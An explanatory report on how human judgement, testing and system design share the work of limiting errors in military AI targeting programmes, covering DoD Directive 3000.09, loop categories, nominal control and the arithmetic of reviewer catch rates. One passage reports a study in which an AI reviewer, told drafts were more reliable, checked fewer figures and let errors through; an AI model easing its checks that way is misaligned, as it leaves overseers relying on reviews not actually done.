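# Human judgement, analysis and system design in military AI programmes

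## Who decides what in a military AI programme

Armed forces use machine learning to sort intelligence, plan supplies, steer vehicles and find targets. Machine-learning software derives patterns from example data instead of following hand-written rules. An AI-enabled system is a military system, armed or not, in which this software performs a function that matters to the mission. Many are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions and formally leave the decision to a person. Others are weapons that can do some or all of the work of finding and striking a target.

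A military AI programme is the budget, schedule and staff that produce an AI system for military use and keep it in service. Its staff can deal with the system's errors in three ways. They can check each output and accept or reject it. They can analyse evidence about the system before and after it enters service, mostly through test and evaluation, which is the planned collection of evidence on whether the system works as required. Or they can design the system so that fewer errors arise, by choosing its purpose, data, screen and limits.

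How far human checks can be relied on is now under debate. In April 2026 the US defence department approved a new targeting doctrine that makes it possible to use more AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. That September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Most of the public evidence is American, with less from Britain, NATO and the United Nations.

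### One programme, from requirement to update

A hypothetical programme produces a tool that scans drone and satellite images, marks objects it classes as military vehicles, and queues each one as a nominated target with a confidence score. The operator, an imagery analyst, accepts or rejects each nomination. Accepted nominations go to a commander, who decides whether to strike. The figures given for this tool below are illustrative.

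The tool's lifecycle runs from its first requirement to its retirement and can be divided in several ways. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 practitioners and scholars, uses nine stages, some of which overlap or repeat. This section looks at who makes the decision at each point and how much that person can still change.

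Political and military leaders first decide whether they want the tool, and a programme manager then turns their decision into a requirement. The manager specifies which vehicles, regions, seasons and sensors the tool must cover, and what it must not do. The AutoPractices Project recommends naming unsuitable uses at this stage and requiring more human intervention where the risk is higher. If the requirement does not state how long an operator needs to judge a nomination, nobody later in the programme has a duty to provide that time.

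Engineers then collect and label images and train the model. Somebody has to decide whether a pickup truck with a covered bed is a military vehicle, and that decision affects every later nomination. If most of the images show desert in summer, the model has few examples of vehicles in snow to learn from. Engineers can change the data, the model and the operator's screen, but no longer the purpose. They also set the confidence threshold above which a detection becomes a nomination. Lowering it means the system misses fewer vehicles but produces more false nominations.

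An engineer who lowers the threshold for nominating targets can reduce the time operators have to review each one. Suppose three operators work an eight-hour shift, which gives 1,440 minutes of attention. With 600 nominations in the queue, each gets 2.4 minutes. If the engineer lowers the threshold and the queue grows to 2,400, each gets 36 seconds, even though the rule that a human approves every target has not changed. Bode (2025) has this kind of effect in mind when she argues, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, that focusing on the person at the end of the process draws attention away from earlier steps such as data preparation.

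Testers decide which conditions to try, with which users, and what counts as a failure. They normally cannot alter the tool, but they can report that it fails in certain conditions, such as snow, recommend limits on its use, or withhold the evidence of success that the manager needs. In a contribution to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wants testers to treat the user as part of the system, including the user's training and mental picture of how the tool works. He adds that the results have to reach the people who decide on the tool's use.

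Lawyers assess whether the forces can use the tool within the law of war in the intended circumstances. They can object or set conditions, such as a ban on using the tool in towns, but they cannot retrain the model. Their review also depends on the tester's evidence. If they don't know how often the tool mistakes buses for troop carriers, they have little basis for judging whether an attack that relies on it would be lawful.

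Once senior officials approve fielding, commanders choose where and when to use the tool, how many operators to assign and how fast they must work through the queue. Commanders can also impose operating limits, meaning the places, times, targets and conditions for which a system has been tested and permitted. A commander who learns about the snow problem can switch the tool off in winter but can't change the images it was trained on.

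The operator has the narrowest power. They can accept or reject a single nomination and, in a well-designed tool, ask for another image or flag a doubt. Rejecting a mistaken nomination removes that error but does not correct its cause.

Each update starts the sequence again, often less formally. When engineers retrain the model on new images, the habits that helped operators spot the old version's mistakes may not suit the new one. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, single out retraining and a move to a new environment as moments when feedback from users is essential, and they expect that teams will sometimes have to redesign and retest quickly in the field. Before the first update arrives, the programme must therefore name someone with the authority to hold updates back.

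As a programme moves through these stages, the people making decisions have less power to change the system but know more about the actual situation. An engineer can remove a whole class of error but will never see the particular truck on the road, while the operator who sees it can fix only that case. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's view that control over design is more stringent than control during use, because it does not assume that a supervising operator understands why the system behaves as it does. Nobody has yet shown by measurement that this argument holds for every system, and it is limited by the fact that designers cannot foresee every battlefield.

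Most suggestions from the practitioners whom the AutoPractices team consulted also dealt with the early stages, although some practitioners remarked that the project's definition of human agency seemed to concern the moment of use. The practitioners volunteered to take part, so their opinions count only as informed advice.

### Why the three kinds of work compete

A military AI programme draws on the same people for careful design, thorough analysis and unhurried checking, so it may be unable to do all three even if it can afford them. An experienced imagery analyst can help write the requirement, label training images, take part in tests, or review nominations on shift, but cannot do all of these in the same week.

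The costs also fall at different times. Design costs come early, before anyone has seen an output. Analysis costs come with each new version and each new environment. Checking costs grow with the number of nominations and continue for as long as the system is used. Three operators on one eight-hour shift a day work 8,760 hours a year. That can still look cheap to a programme manager who is short of money, because a military unit, not the programme, will pay the operators. A manager who saves on design may therefore only be shifting the cost to the unit.

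Some useful work is easy to postpone under a tight schedule because a visitor to a demonstration would not notice it. One example is building the means to keep records of the tool's data, versions and outputs, which investigators need to find out afterwards why it nominated a bus. This takes significant work and raises the cost of the system, according to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of American recommendations for national security agencies that treats the expense as a necessary investment. Another example is the study of how people use the equipment, called human factors. A symposium summary from the NATO STO, the alliance's science and technology organisation, raised the worry that human factors would become "the first victim of speed (again)".

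Staff shortages make the choice harder. Bode notes that many militaries, including Japan's and Britain's, struggle to recruit and keep people, and see AI as a possible remedy. If a force buys the image tool because it lacks analysts, a safety plan that relies on analysts to review every nomination carefully is flawed from the start.

The three kinds of work inform each other. Engineers learn where the model fails from the nominations that operators reject, and operators use test results to judge which nominations deserve suspicion. But someone has to record the rejections, sort them and send them to the engineers, which also takes staff time.

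### In the loop, on the loop, and the Pentagon's categories

Most discussion of human control refers to a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless the person stops it, and Bode points out that the person may have only a short time to do so. When the human is off the loop, the system finds and attacks targets with no human involvement or oversight.

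The US Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

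*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, matches the first two loop terms to these categories but warns that the fit is rough. The last column below shows what each would mean if someone connected the image tool to an armed drone.

| Person's place | Nearest Pentagon category | The image tool with an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
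| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The drone strikes only vehicles that an operator has accepted |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The drone strikes nominated vehicles unless the operator cancels in time |
| Off the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | The drone strikes nominated vehicles and nobody can cancel |

The fit is rough partly because of timing. A homing missile that flies on by itself after launch can count as semi-autonomous because an operator chose its target earlier, even though nobody approves what it does in its final seconds. Another reason is the meaning of "group". The Pentagon accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank, so an order to strike any tank of a given model would leave the selection to the machine. Just Security describes a harder case, in which drones set off towards a formation that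 aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier and arrive to find that the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks under the original selection.

A weapon's category can also depend on how its owners use it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. In Just Security's reading, the drone could be an autonomous weapon, but procedure and system design make it semi-autonomous. A change of procedure could put it in the autonomous category.

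Without a weapon attached, the notional tool fits none of the three categories. It is a decision-support system, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomy covers only weapon systems. Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that, contrary to common belief, the policy does not require a human in the loop even for weapons.

### When control is only nominal

An operator who accepts or rejects every nomination is plainly in the loop, but does not necessarily control anything. Boardman and McNeish describe nominal human control as a person taking part mainly to satisfy a policy, or to absorb the blame when something goes wrong, while having little or no power over the outcome. Such a person lacks the time, information or power to change the result.

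To make the difference easier to examine, a NATO research team broke human control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. With the image tool, a human can approve every target and still have too little of all six.

The operator's screen limits freedom of choice. It has one button to accept and one to reject, with no way to answer "unsure" or ask for a second image. If a rejection also requires a written reason and an acceptance takes one click, a tired operator has a motive to accept.

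An operator cannot effectively influence the system if their rejections do not last. For example, the operator rejects a bus, but the next satellite pass produces a new image and the same bus returns to the queue. A commander can also influence the system in advance by excluding bus depots from the search area, but the operator in this example has no way to request that exclusion.

Time is the simplest to see. At 36 seconds per nomination, an operator can look at the picture but can hardly consult another source.

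The screen limits understanding of the situation because it shows only a tight crop around the vehicle. The clinic next door is outside the frame, and the notice that an aid convoy would use the road that morning is in another database. Bode observes that the data and outputs of decision-support systems usually lack the context people need to make sense of human behaviour, so a better model alone may not fix the problem.

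Understanding the system means knowing where an output comes from and how far to trust it. Suppose the nomination carries a score of 0.9. The operator may take this to mean that nine in ten such nominations are right. That could be true in summer desert, where the training images came from, but badly wrong in snow, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the two cases.

Finally, prediction requires some idea of how the tool will behave in conditions that have not yet arisen. An operator who trained on the previous version, using clean images, cannot say how the current version will respond to decoys or smoke.

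The operator cannot fix any of these faults while operating the system. The engineer and the designer control the threshold and the screen, the commander controls the staffing, and the programme manager decided whether to pay for training and for tests in snow. An inspector who asked only whether a human approves each target would miss them all.

A quick approval can still reflect real judgement, since a trained analyst can reject a proposed target that is obviously a bus in five seconds. Control doesn't always require live supervision either. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that such supervision is sometimes impossible, because an enemy jams communications, a defensive weapon must fire faster than a person can react, or there are more systems than people to watch them. People must then exercise control beforehand by limiting where and when a system operates and what it may do, which puts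 a heavier burden on those who set the limits.

GovConExec reports that the research group that took up this work issued its final report on 14 January 2026. In it, the group lists 17 possible methods for keeping control, from design guidelines to organisational training, and stresses that no universal solution exists, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group also drafted system requirements from the six dimensions. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets are in the original, and each programme has to replace the bracketed phrase with a figure and a test. For the image tool, the manager would have to write down a number of seconds per nomination, and the testers would have to find out whether operators given that much time actually reject the buses.

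## How human review and better design each reduce errors

A reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation and an engineer who prevents it both reduce the number of wrong actions. A short calculation puts the two on the same scale. Suppose a system makes N recommendations and a share e of them is wrong. Reviewers reject a share c of the wrong ones, which is their catch rate, and mistakenly reject a share r of the right ones. Then:

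- wrong actions = N × e × (1 − c)
- valid recommendations lost = N × (1 − e) × r

Suppose, using invented figures, that the image tool makes 1,000 nominations and 10% of them are buses, lorries and other civilian objects. If reviewers catch 30% of those 100 errors and commanders act on every nomination that passes review, 70 of their actions will be wrong. The programme can try to reduce that number by improving the review, the design or both.

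| Change | Share wrong (e) | Catch rate (c) | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 70 |
| Better review | 10% | 60% | 40 |
| Better design | 6% | 30% | 42 |
| Better design, but reviewers catch less | 6% | 20% | 48 |
| Better design and better review | 6% | 60% | 24 |

Because the formula multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss, the same proportional cut in either has the same effect. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 6% removes two-fifths of the wrong actions. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would have to catch 58% for the same reduction. If they already caught 90%, they would only need to reach 94%, though those last few points may be the hardest to gain.

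The arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer design, but military safety engineers still prefer it. DoD's *System Safety Engineering*, a web page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, describes a discipline that first tries to eliminate hazards, then reduces the risk from any that remain. Whether that order suits an AI programme depends on what each improvement costs and whether e, c and r can change independently.

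### Catching more errors costs valid targets

Signal detection theory, the psychology of how people tell signal from noise, explains why c and r tend to rise together. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. The theory assumes that the reviewer mentally scores each nomination for how suspicious it looks. Wrong nominations score higher on average than correct ones, but the scores overlap, because some buses look like troop carriers and some troop carriers look odd under netting. The reviewer rejects every nomination that scores above a certain threshold.

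The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It equals z(c) − z(r), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. If the reviewer becomes stricter, the threshold moves but d′ stays the same.

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity, d′, is 1. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors then also rejects about 6% of the valid nominations, or 57 out of 900. If the same reviewer becomes suspicious enough to catch 60%, wrongful rejections rise to 23%, or 205. The unit avoids 30 more wrong actions but loses almost 150 more valid targets. To catch 60% without rejecting more valid nominations, the reviewer would need a d′ of about 1.8, which takes better evidence, more training or more time. A tester who counts only caught errors cannot distinguish the more suspicious reviewer from the more sensitive one. *Measuring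 the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising items among the errors, which for the image tool would mean real military vehicles that look civilian.

The engineer's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off, between missed vehicles and false nominations. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an example of guarding a military camp. Cameras detect people moving nearby, and the AI assigns similar confidence to playing and running, and lower confidence to digging, which is still quite possible. Guards who react to any chance of digging will eventually confront children, but guards who wait for certainty may miss somebody burying a bomb. The officer in the example gets more information and identifies the people as children playing. The extra information raises sensitivity, so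 the officer avoids the trade-off in this case, though getting it takes time.

When no more information is coming, somebody has to choose. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each mistake is. In simplified form, a reviewer should reject a nomination when the evidence is at least this many times likelier for a wrong nomination than for a right one:

(1 − e) / e × (harm of rejecting a right one / harm of accepting a wrong one)

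If e is 10%, the first term is 9. If striking a bus is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the result is 1, and the reviewer should reject if the evidence leans towards error at all. If it is 90 times as bad, the result is 0.1, and the reviewer should reject unless the evidence favours a real target by more than ten to one. Engineers have no authority to set this ratio, and a tired operator shouldn't have to decide it afresh every two minutes. Commanders could set it, within limits from political leaders and lawyers, and engineers could translate it into a score that testers then verify.

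*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes software that would give commanders some say in which AI detections an analyst must re-inspect. The software would decide by combining the commander's tolerance for risk with the AI's confidence. The other detections would move on to the next stage, although a person would still authorise every strike. This approach has a weakness, because classifiers make more mistakes in conditions unlike their training data, as the paper acknowledges, and an analyst would not re-inspect a mistake made with high confidence.

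Reviewers' thresholds can also shift without anyone intending it. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), when an AI reports a match, this affects how much evidence the analyst then considers sufficient. So a designer who puts "military vehicle, 0.9" at the top of the screen has already influenced c and r.

### Why reviewers may catch less when the system improves

The fourth row of the table assumed that the catch rate drops from 30% to 20% once errors are rarer. There is good evidence for the direction of that change, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets fell from 50% of cases to 1%.

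*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of how people detect rare and common targets, drawn from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices.

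The size of the drop in the table is a guess. Caruso and colleagues compared targets that appeared in about half of cases with targets in 30% or fewer, a much bigger change than from 10% to 6%. The shift was also stronger when people learned immediately whether each answer was right, which imagery analysts often learn late or never. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results.

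Better systems may also leave errors that are harder for reviewers to catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people whom commercial software had mistaken for the same person. At a lenient setting, where the software makes between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At a setting a hundred times stricter, they accepted 21%, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. The strict setting still lets far fewer false matches through overall, because the software makes a hundredth as many and the share that reviewers accept rises only about two and a half times.

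The same experiment gives a value for r. Volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they would have rejected a third of the software's correct answers, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may have made volunteers more likely to answer "different", and the true pairs were deliberately difficult. Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers did better with some algorithms than with others of similar accuracy. A programme choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose mistakes its operators can spot more easily.

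Reviewers may also try less hard. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm of a missed error. As the tool improves, the worker checks less, so missed errors remain the same share of all outputs until checking is no longer worth the time and the worker stops. With the table's figures, a worker willing to miss an error in 7% of all nominations would stop checking when e fell to 6%, and 60 wrong actions would follow. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, not people. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. A programme can limit this by setting a minimum review time in the requirement.

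Even in that extreme case, 60 wrong actions are fewer than the original 70. A better design reduces wrong actions, however much less vigilant reviewers become, as long as its error rate is below the old rate of wrong actions, which was 70 in 1,000 nominations, or 7%. But if engineers cut errors only to 8% and the catch rate fell to 10%, 72 wrong actions would remain, two more than before the redesign.

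### Errors the reviewer cannot see

So far, a reviewer could in principle catch every error. Suppose instead that half of the 100 errors come from data the reviewer also relies on. For instance, the tool and the analyst might both consult an old intelligence file that lists a bus depot as a barracks. Reviewers who caught 60% of errors in a trial, where they had separate evidence for every case, now catch none of the 50 shared errors and 60% of the other 50, which leaves 70 wrong actions. The programme had the same number at a 30% catch rate, so the added review has not prevented any more wrong actions.

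If s is the share of errors that come from shared data, the effective catch rate is (1 − s) × c. In this example, even perfect reviewers would leave 50 wrong actions. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found the same limit in a simulation of US food benefit payments, in which AI flags suspect cases for people to correct. Raising the AI's detection rate to 100% for the error types it could detect did not help it find the other types. Ordinary human review of unflagged cases found some further errors because the reviewers did not depend on the AI's flags.

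A second reviewer does not help much if both consult the same file. Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 16% if their mistakes were unrelated, but close to 40% if they had the same blind spots. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI programs that check AI-written code. So under a rule that two people must sign each nomination, reviewers could miss 16 of every 100 errors or nearly 40, and no one could tell which from the signatures.

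Agreement between a person and an AI can mislead when both rely on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that applies easily to military settings. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the second flag rests on the same evidence as the first, the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent believes it is 83.1%. In the paper's model, when the evidence overlaps moderately, a weak AI can make a person's decisions worse than they would be without it.

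The remedy is mostly better design. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a similar model and concludes that engineers should train AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know. Designers can also give the reviewer information the tool did not have, such as a radar track or the aid agency's convoy schedule. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measured how much information military analysts and their tools have in common. A programme can estimate this overlap by tracing a sample of past errors back to the data that caused them.

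### Paying for every case or paying once

Reviewers spend time on every recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. Reviewing 1,000 cases takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 167 hours at 10 minutes each. To estimate how many more errors reviewers would catch with more time, Lijo uses a formula from wartime search theory. It gives the chance of finding an error within V minutes as 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. If k is five minutes, reviewers catch 6% of errors in 20 seconds and 86% in 10 minutes.

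The formula also estimates the effect of a longer queue. The image tool's operators would catch 38% of the errors at 600 nominations a day, which allows 2.4 minutes for each, but only 11% at 2,400 a day, which allows 36 seconds. Even if the share of wrong nominations stayed at 10%, the number missed would rise from 37 a day to 213. Real errors are less uniform than the formula assumes, since an analyst can spot some buses instantly and will never spot others.

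Design work is mostly done once. Suppose the redesign that cuts errors from 10% to 6% takes 2,000 hours. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 60% instead would leave about as many wrong actions. By the same formula, this would increase review time from 1.8 to 4.6 minutes per nomination, or 47 extra hours per 1,000 nominations. After about 43,000 nominations, or ten weeks at 600 a day, the extra review would have taken more time than the redesign.

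That holds only while the model and the environment stay the same. If the unit moved to new terrain every month and engineers had to repeat the work each time, longer review would take less work. Each new version also needs fresh evidence of its error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs in fewer than 1% of cases, auditors need to check about 300 cases in a row without finding an error, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. These audits are also human review, but the programme needs them only once per version.

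Some properties of a system suit a single check before use better than others. safeaipro's *AI human oversight*, a blog post summarising a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, contrasts a factory robot, which engineers can confine to its work area before anyone switches it on, with a medical diagnosis, which a doctor has to judge patient by patient. Engineers can establish in advance that the image tool never nominates anything inside a protected zone, but whether a truck outside the zone belongs to the enemy has to be decided case by case.

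Programmes can also concentrate the same review hours on fewer cases. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and concerned exams, but a simple calculation also supports concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose 200 of the image tool's 1,000 nominations have low confidence scores and contain 60 of the 100 errors. Reviewers who spend all their time on those 200 have 8.9 minutes for each instead of 1.8, catch 50 errors instead of 30, and leave 50 wrong actions instead of 70. The other 800 nominations, including 40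 errors, then go through unchecked. Leaving outputs unchecked in this way may be tolerable for a tool that plans deliveries of spare parts.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula gives every wrong action the same weight. Lowrance and colleagues mention a classifier that mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-90, an error that rarely changes whether a strike is justified. Seventy such errors do less harm than one attack on an ambulance. A redesign could therefore cut e from 10% to 6% and still make things worse if the errors it removed were harmless. Programmes should run the calculation separately for each type of error.

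The formula also starts from what the system recommends, so it omits vehicles that the tool never nominated, and people reviewing the queue cannot find them. Lowrance and colleagues propose that analysts spot-check raw images without AI cues and add the missed vehicles to the training data. The formula also omits delay, although a valid target that drives away while it waits in the queue is lost, just as if a reviewer had rejected it.

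An enemy will try to make the system err more often. It can hide its vehicles in ways it learns the tool overlooks, and once it knows what triggers a nomination, it can flood the queue with decoys, which raises the error rate e and leaves reviewers less time for each case. If it discovers that high-confidence nominations skip review, it has a reason to induce mistakes that the tool makes with high confidence. An error rate measured before the war does not account for these adaptations.

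The values of e and c do not determine whether an attack is lawful. If a system correctly identifies a military vehicle parked beside a clinic, the formula counts the recommendation as right, but striking the vehicle could still be illegal. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, points out that a commander with 90 seconds to decide still has duties to distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that journalists linked to approvals after about 20 seconds, though the Israeli military called the journalists' figures baseless. The article argues that whether reviewers had 20 seconds or 200, and whether 10% or 1% of the recommendations were wrong, the armed force still needed a stated procedure for how a person exercises authority over the strike. It also calls for a trigger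 for new legal reviews when engineers update or retrain a model, which would add lawyers' time to each redesign.

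## What governments require of human judgement

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 21 November 2012, when Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09, according to Breaking Defense. A revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds the armed services, the military commands and the defence agencies. It does not prohibit any particular weapon. Because it is departmental policy rather than a statute, a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

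The policy's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule applies to the weapon's design, while separate clauses require the people who use it to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the judgement can come hours before an attack, when a commander decides to release a weapon over a given area. The policy therefore does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz pointed out.

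Other clauses make the rule more specific. If an engineer connects the image tool to an armed drone, the drone must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. The operator's screen must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the drone will take by itself. It must also show the system's state and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". None of these clauses gives a number of seconds, a catch rate or an error rate.

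The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. It also excludes any system that is not a weapon, such as the image tool on its own.

### Two reviews by senior officials

The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A prototype in operational use counts as fielded, so a programme cannot avoid the second review by calling its weapon experimental.

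At the earlier review, officials verify that the design would allow appropriate human judgement and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also verify that the programme has a plan for realistic tests and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the later review, the programme must have demonstrated that its screens, training and tactics allow appropriate human judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It must also have a way to detect changes in the environment, the data or the pattern of use.

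The earlier review still comes fairly late. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in the largest programmes, and after the preliminary design review in others. By then engineers have usually settled the weapon's purpose, its sensors and the outline of its software. The officials can refuse approval, but fundamentally changing the operator's role is already expensive.

A weapon that has passed both reviews needs new ones if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". If engineers retrain the armed image tool to recognise vehicles in snow, they have changed the algorithm and perhaps the environment, and someone has to decide whether the change is large enough to require new reviews. A working group of government staff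 can advise on that. Even an update too small for a new senior review needs testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon test office, which the department has since cut, directs much of that testing.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
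- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as electronic jamming.

The exemptions for defensive weapons exist because a ship's crew facing thirty incoming missiles cannot deliberate over each one, and because the targets have nobody inside. An exempt weapon must still satisfy the rule on human judgement and go through testing and legal review. Under the directive, the under secretary for acquisition must also make programmes document why an exemption applies, and commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon outside the exemption.

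The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for a tool like the one that nominates vehicles. A drone that strikes only what an operator has accepted needs no senior review, however little time the operator has for each nomination. An approval step that gives the operator only nominal control can therefore exempt a weapon from that review. The programme would still have to let its operators exercise "appropriate" judgement, but its own managers, testers and lawyers would decide whether it had done so.

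In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior reviews. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only those reviews, so the design rule, the testing requirements and the duty to conduct a legal review still apply.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines target selection, failure and unintended engagement, but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase undefined, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts vehicles among houses need different amounts of judgement at different times. A fixed minimum of two minutes per target would make the gun useless and might still be too little for the drone. A flexible standard is also less likely than a list of permitted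 designs to become outdated as technology changes.

Because "appropriate" has no set threshold, no programme can clearly fail the test. One programme gives operators 36 seconds and another gives them 2.4 minutes, and both times can count as appropriate. A tester who finds that operators reject only 30% of the civilian vehicles has no required rate to compare that with. The NATO research team's "[sufficient time]" is equally vague, but the brackets at least show that a figure is missing.

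The Department of Defense assigns officials to supply some of the missing figures. The under secretary for research oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions, and works with the department's chief AI officer to turn its ethical principles for AI into "concrete, testable requirements". Whether the phrase has any practical meaning in a given programme therefore depends on documents below the directive, and on whether those officials have the staff to write them.

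Other terms have the same problem. Programmes must minimise failures, which according to the glossary means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but not avoiding all risk by never firing. This definition sensibly allows for the trade-off between catching errors and losing valid targets, but it doesn't specify how many valid targets a programme should be willing to lose to prevent one wrongful strike.

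The definition of an unintended engagement is also ambiguous. It covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Suppose an operator accepts a nominated bus as a target, believing it is a troop carrier. The operator intended to strike that vehicle, but not a bus. A narrow reading would exclude such cases and count only those in which the weapon hit something nobody had chosen. A programme could then report few unintended engagements even if its operators approved many wrong targets.

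CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper, questions the directive's scope and argues for treating the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring tools like the image tool under the policy even without a drone attached. It would also give officials far more to review, since the same software may serve both logistics staff and a targeting cell.

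### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the defence department. The strategy aims to speed up the department's deployment of AI and sets metrics for this, including a target of making new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements that impede a programme. It also directs officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, so that suppliers cannot prohibit uses the law permits.

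Speed metrics do not rule out careful testing, and keeping old software is also risky. An operator who waits two years for a model that mistakes fewer buses for troop carriers will make avoidable errors in the meantime. But a deployment date is easier to track than the rate at which operators catch a model's errors, which has to be measured by experiment. If superiors track only the date, a programme manager has a reason to postpone studying how operators use the screen. Thirty days is also very little time to find out how operators' errors change with a new model.

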